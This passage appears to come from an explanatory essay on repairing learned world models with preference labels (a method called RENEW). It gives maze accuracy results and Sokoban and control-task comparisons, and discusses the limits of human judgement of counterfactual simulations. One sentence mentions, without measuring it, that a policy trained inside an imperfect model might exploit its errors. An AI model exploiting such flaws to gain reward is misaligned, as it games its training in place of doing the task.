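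| Maze size | Before repair | Random comparisons | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 labels from random comparisons made the model slightly worse, while RENEW cut its error by about a third. But on two simple control tasks with continuous movement, random comparisons gave lower errors than RENEW when both methods had many training updates.

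Each preference carries little information. A model trained from scratch needed about a million preference labels to match or beat one trained on 1,000 recorded moves. A program, not a person, produced the labels by comparing each simulated move with the true one. The experiments measured the repaired models' accuracy and disagreement, but not whether a policy trained in them would exploit them less.

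### Human judgement of unseen counterfactuals

People are probably worse at correcting a causal model of public reactions. A car driving through a wall looks wrong to anyone, but a simulated town where fuel companies cause a shortage may look as plausible as one where drivers cause it.

Looking at more simulations doesn't solve this. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that two simulations can each look plausible and still give a false comparison if hidden background conditions differ between them. For example, a simulated week with an announcement might include a cold spell, while the simulated week without the announcement does not. An annotator who judged each week separately could approve both, although much of the difference between them would come from the weather.

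RENEW's way of choosing questions would also miss any misrouting that all the models share, because it looks for disagreement between them.

Human knowledge can still help with individual steps. A dispatcher at a fuel company may know whether forecasts ever change the delivery schedule. People who know the town could reject the model in which drivers respond to a shortage warning by buying less petrol, even though it fits the records perfectly. Such judgements can narrow the range of s, but choosing between 0.1 and 0.2 would require measurements.
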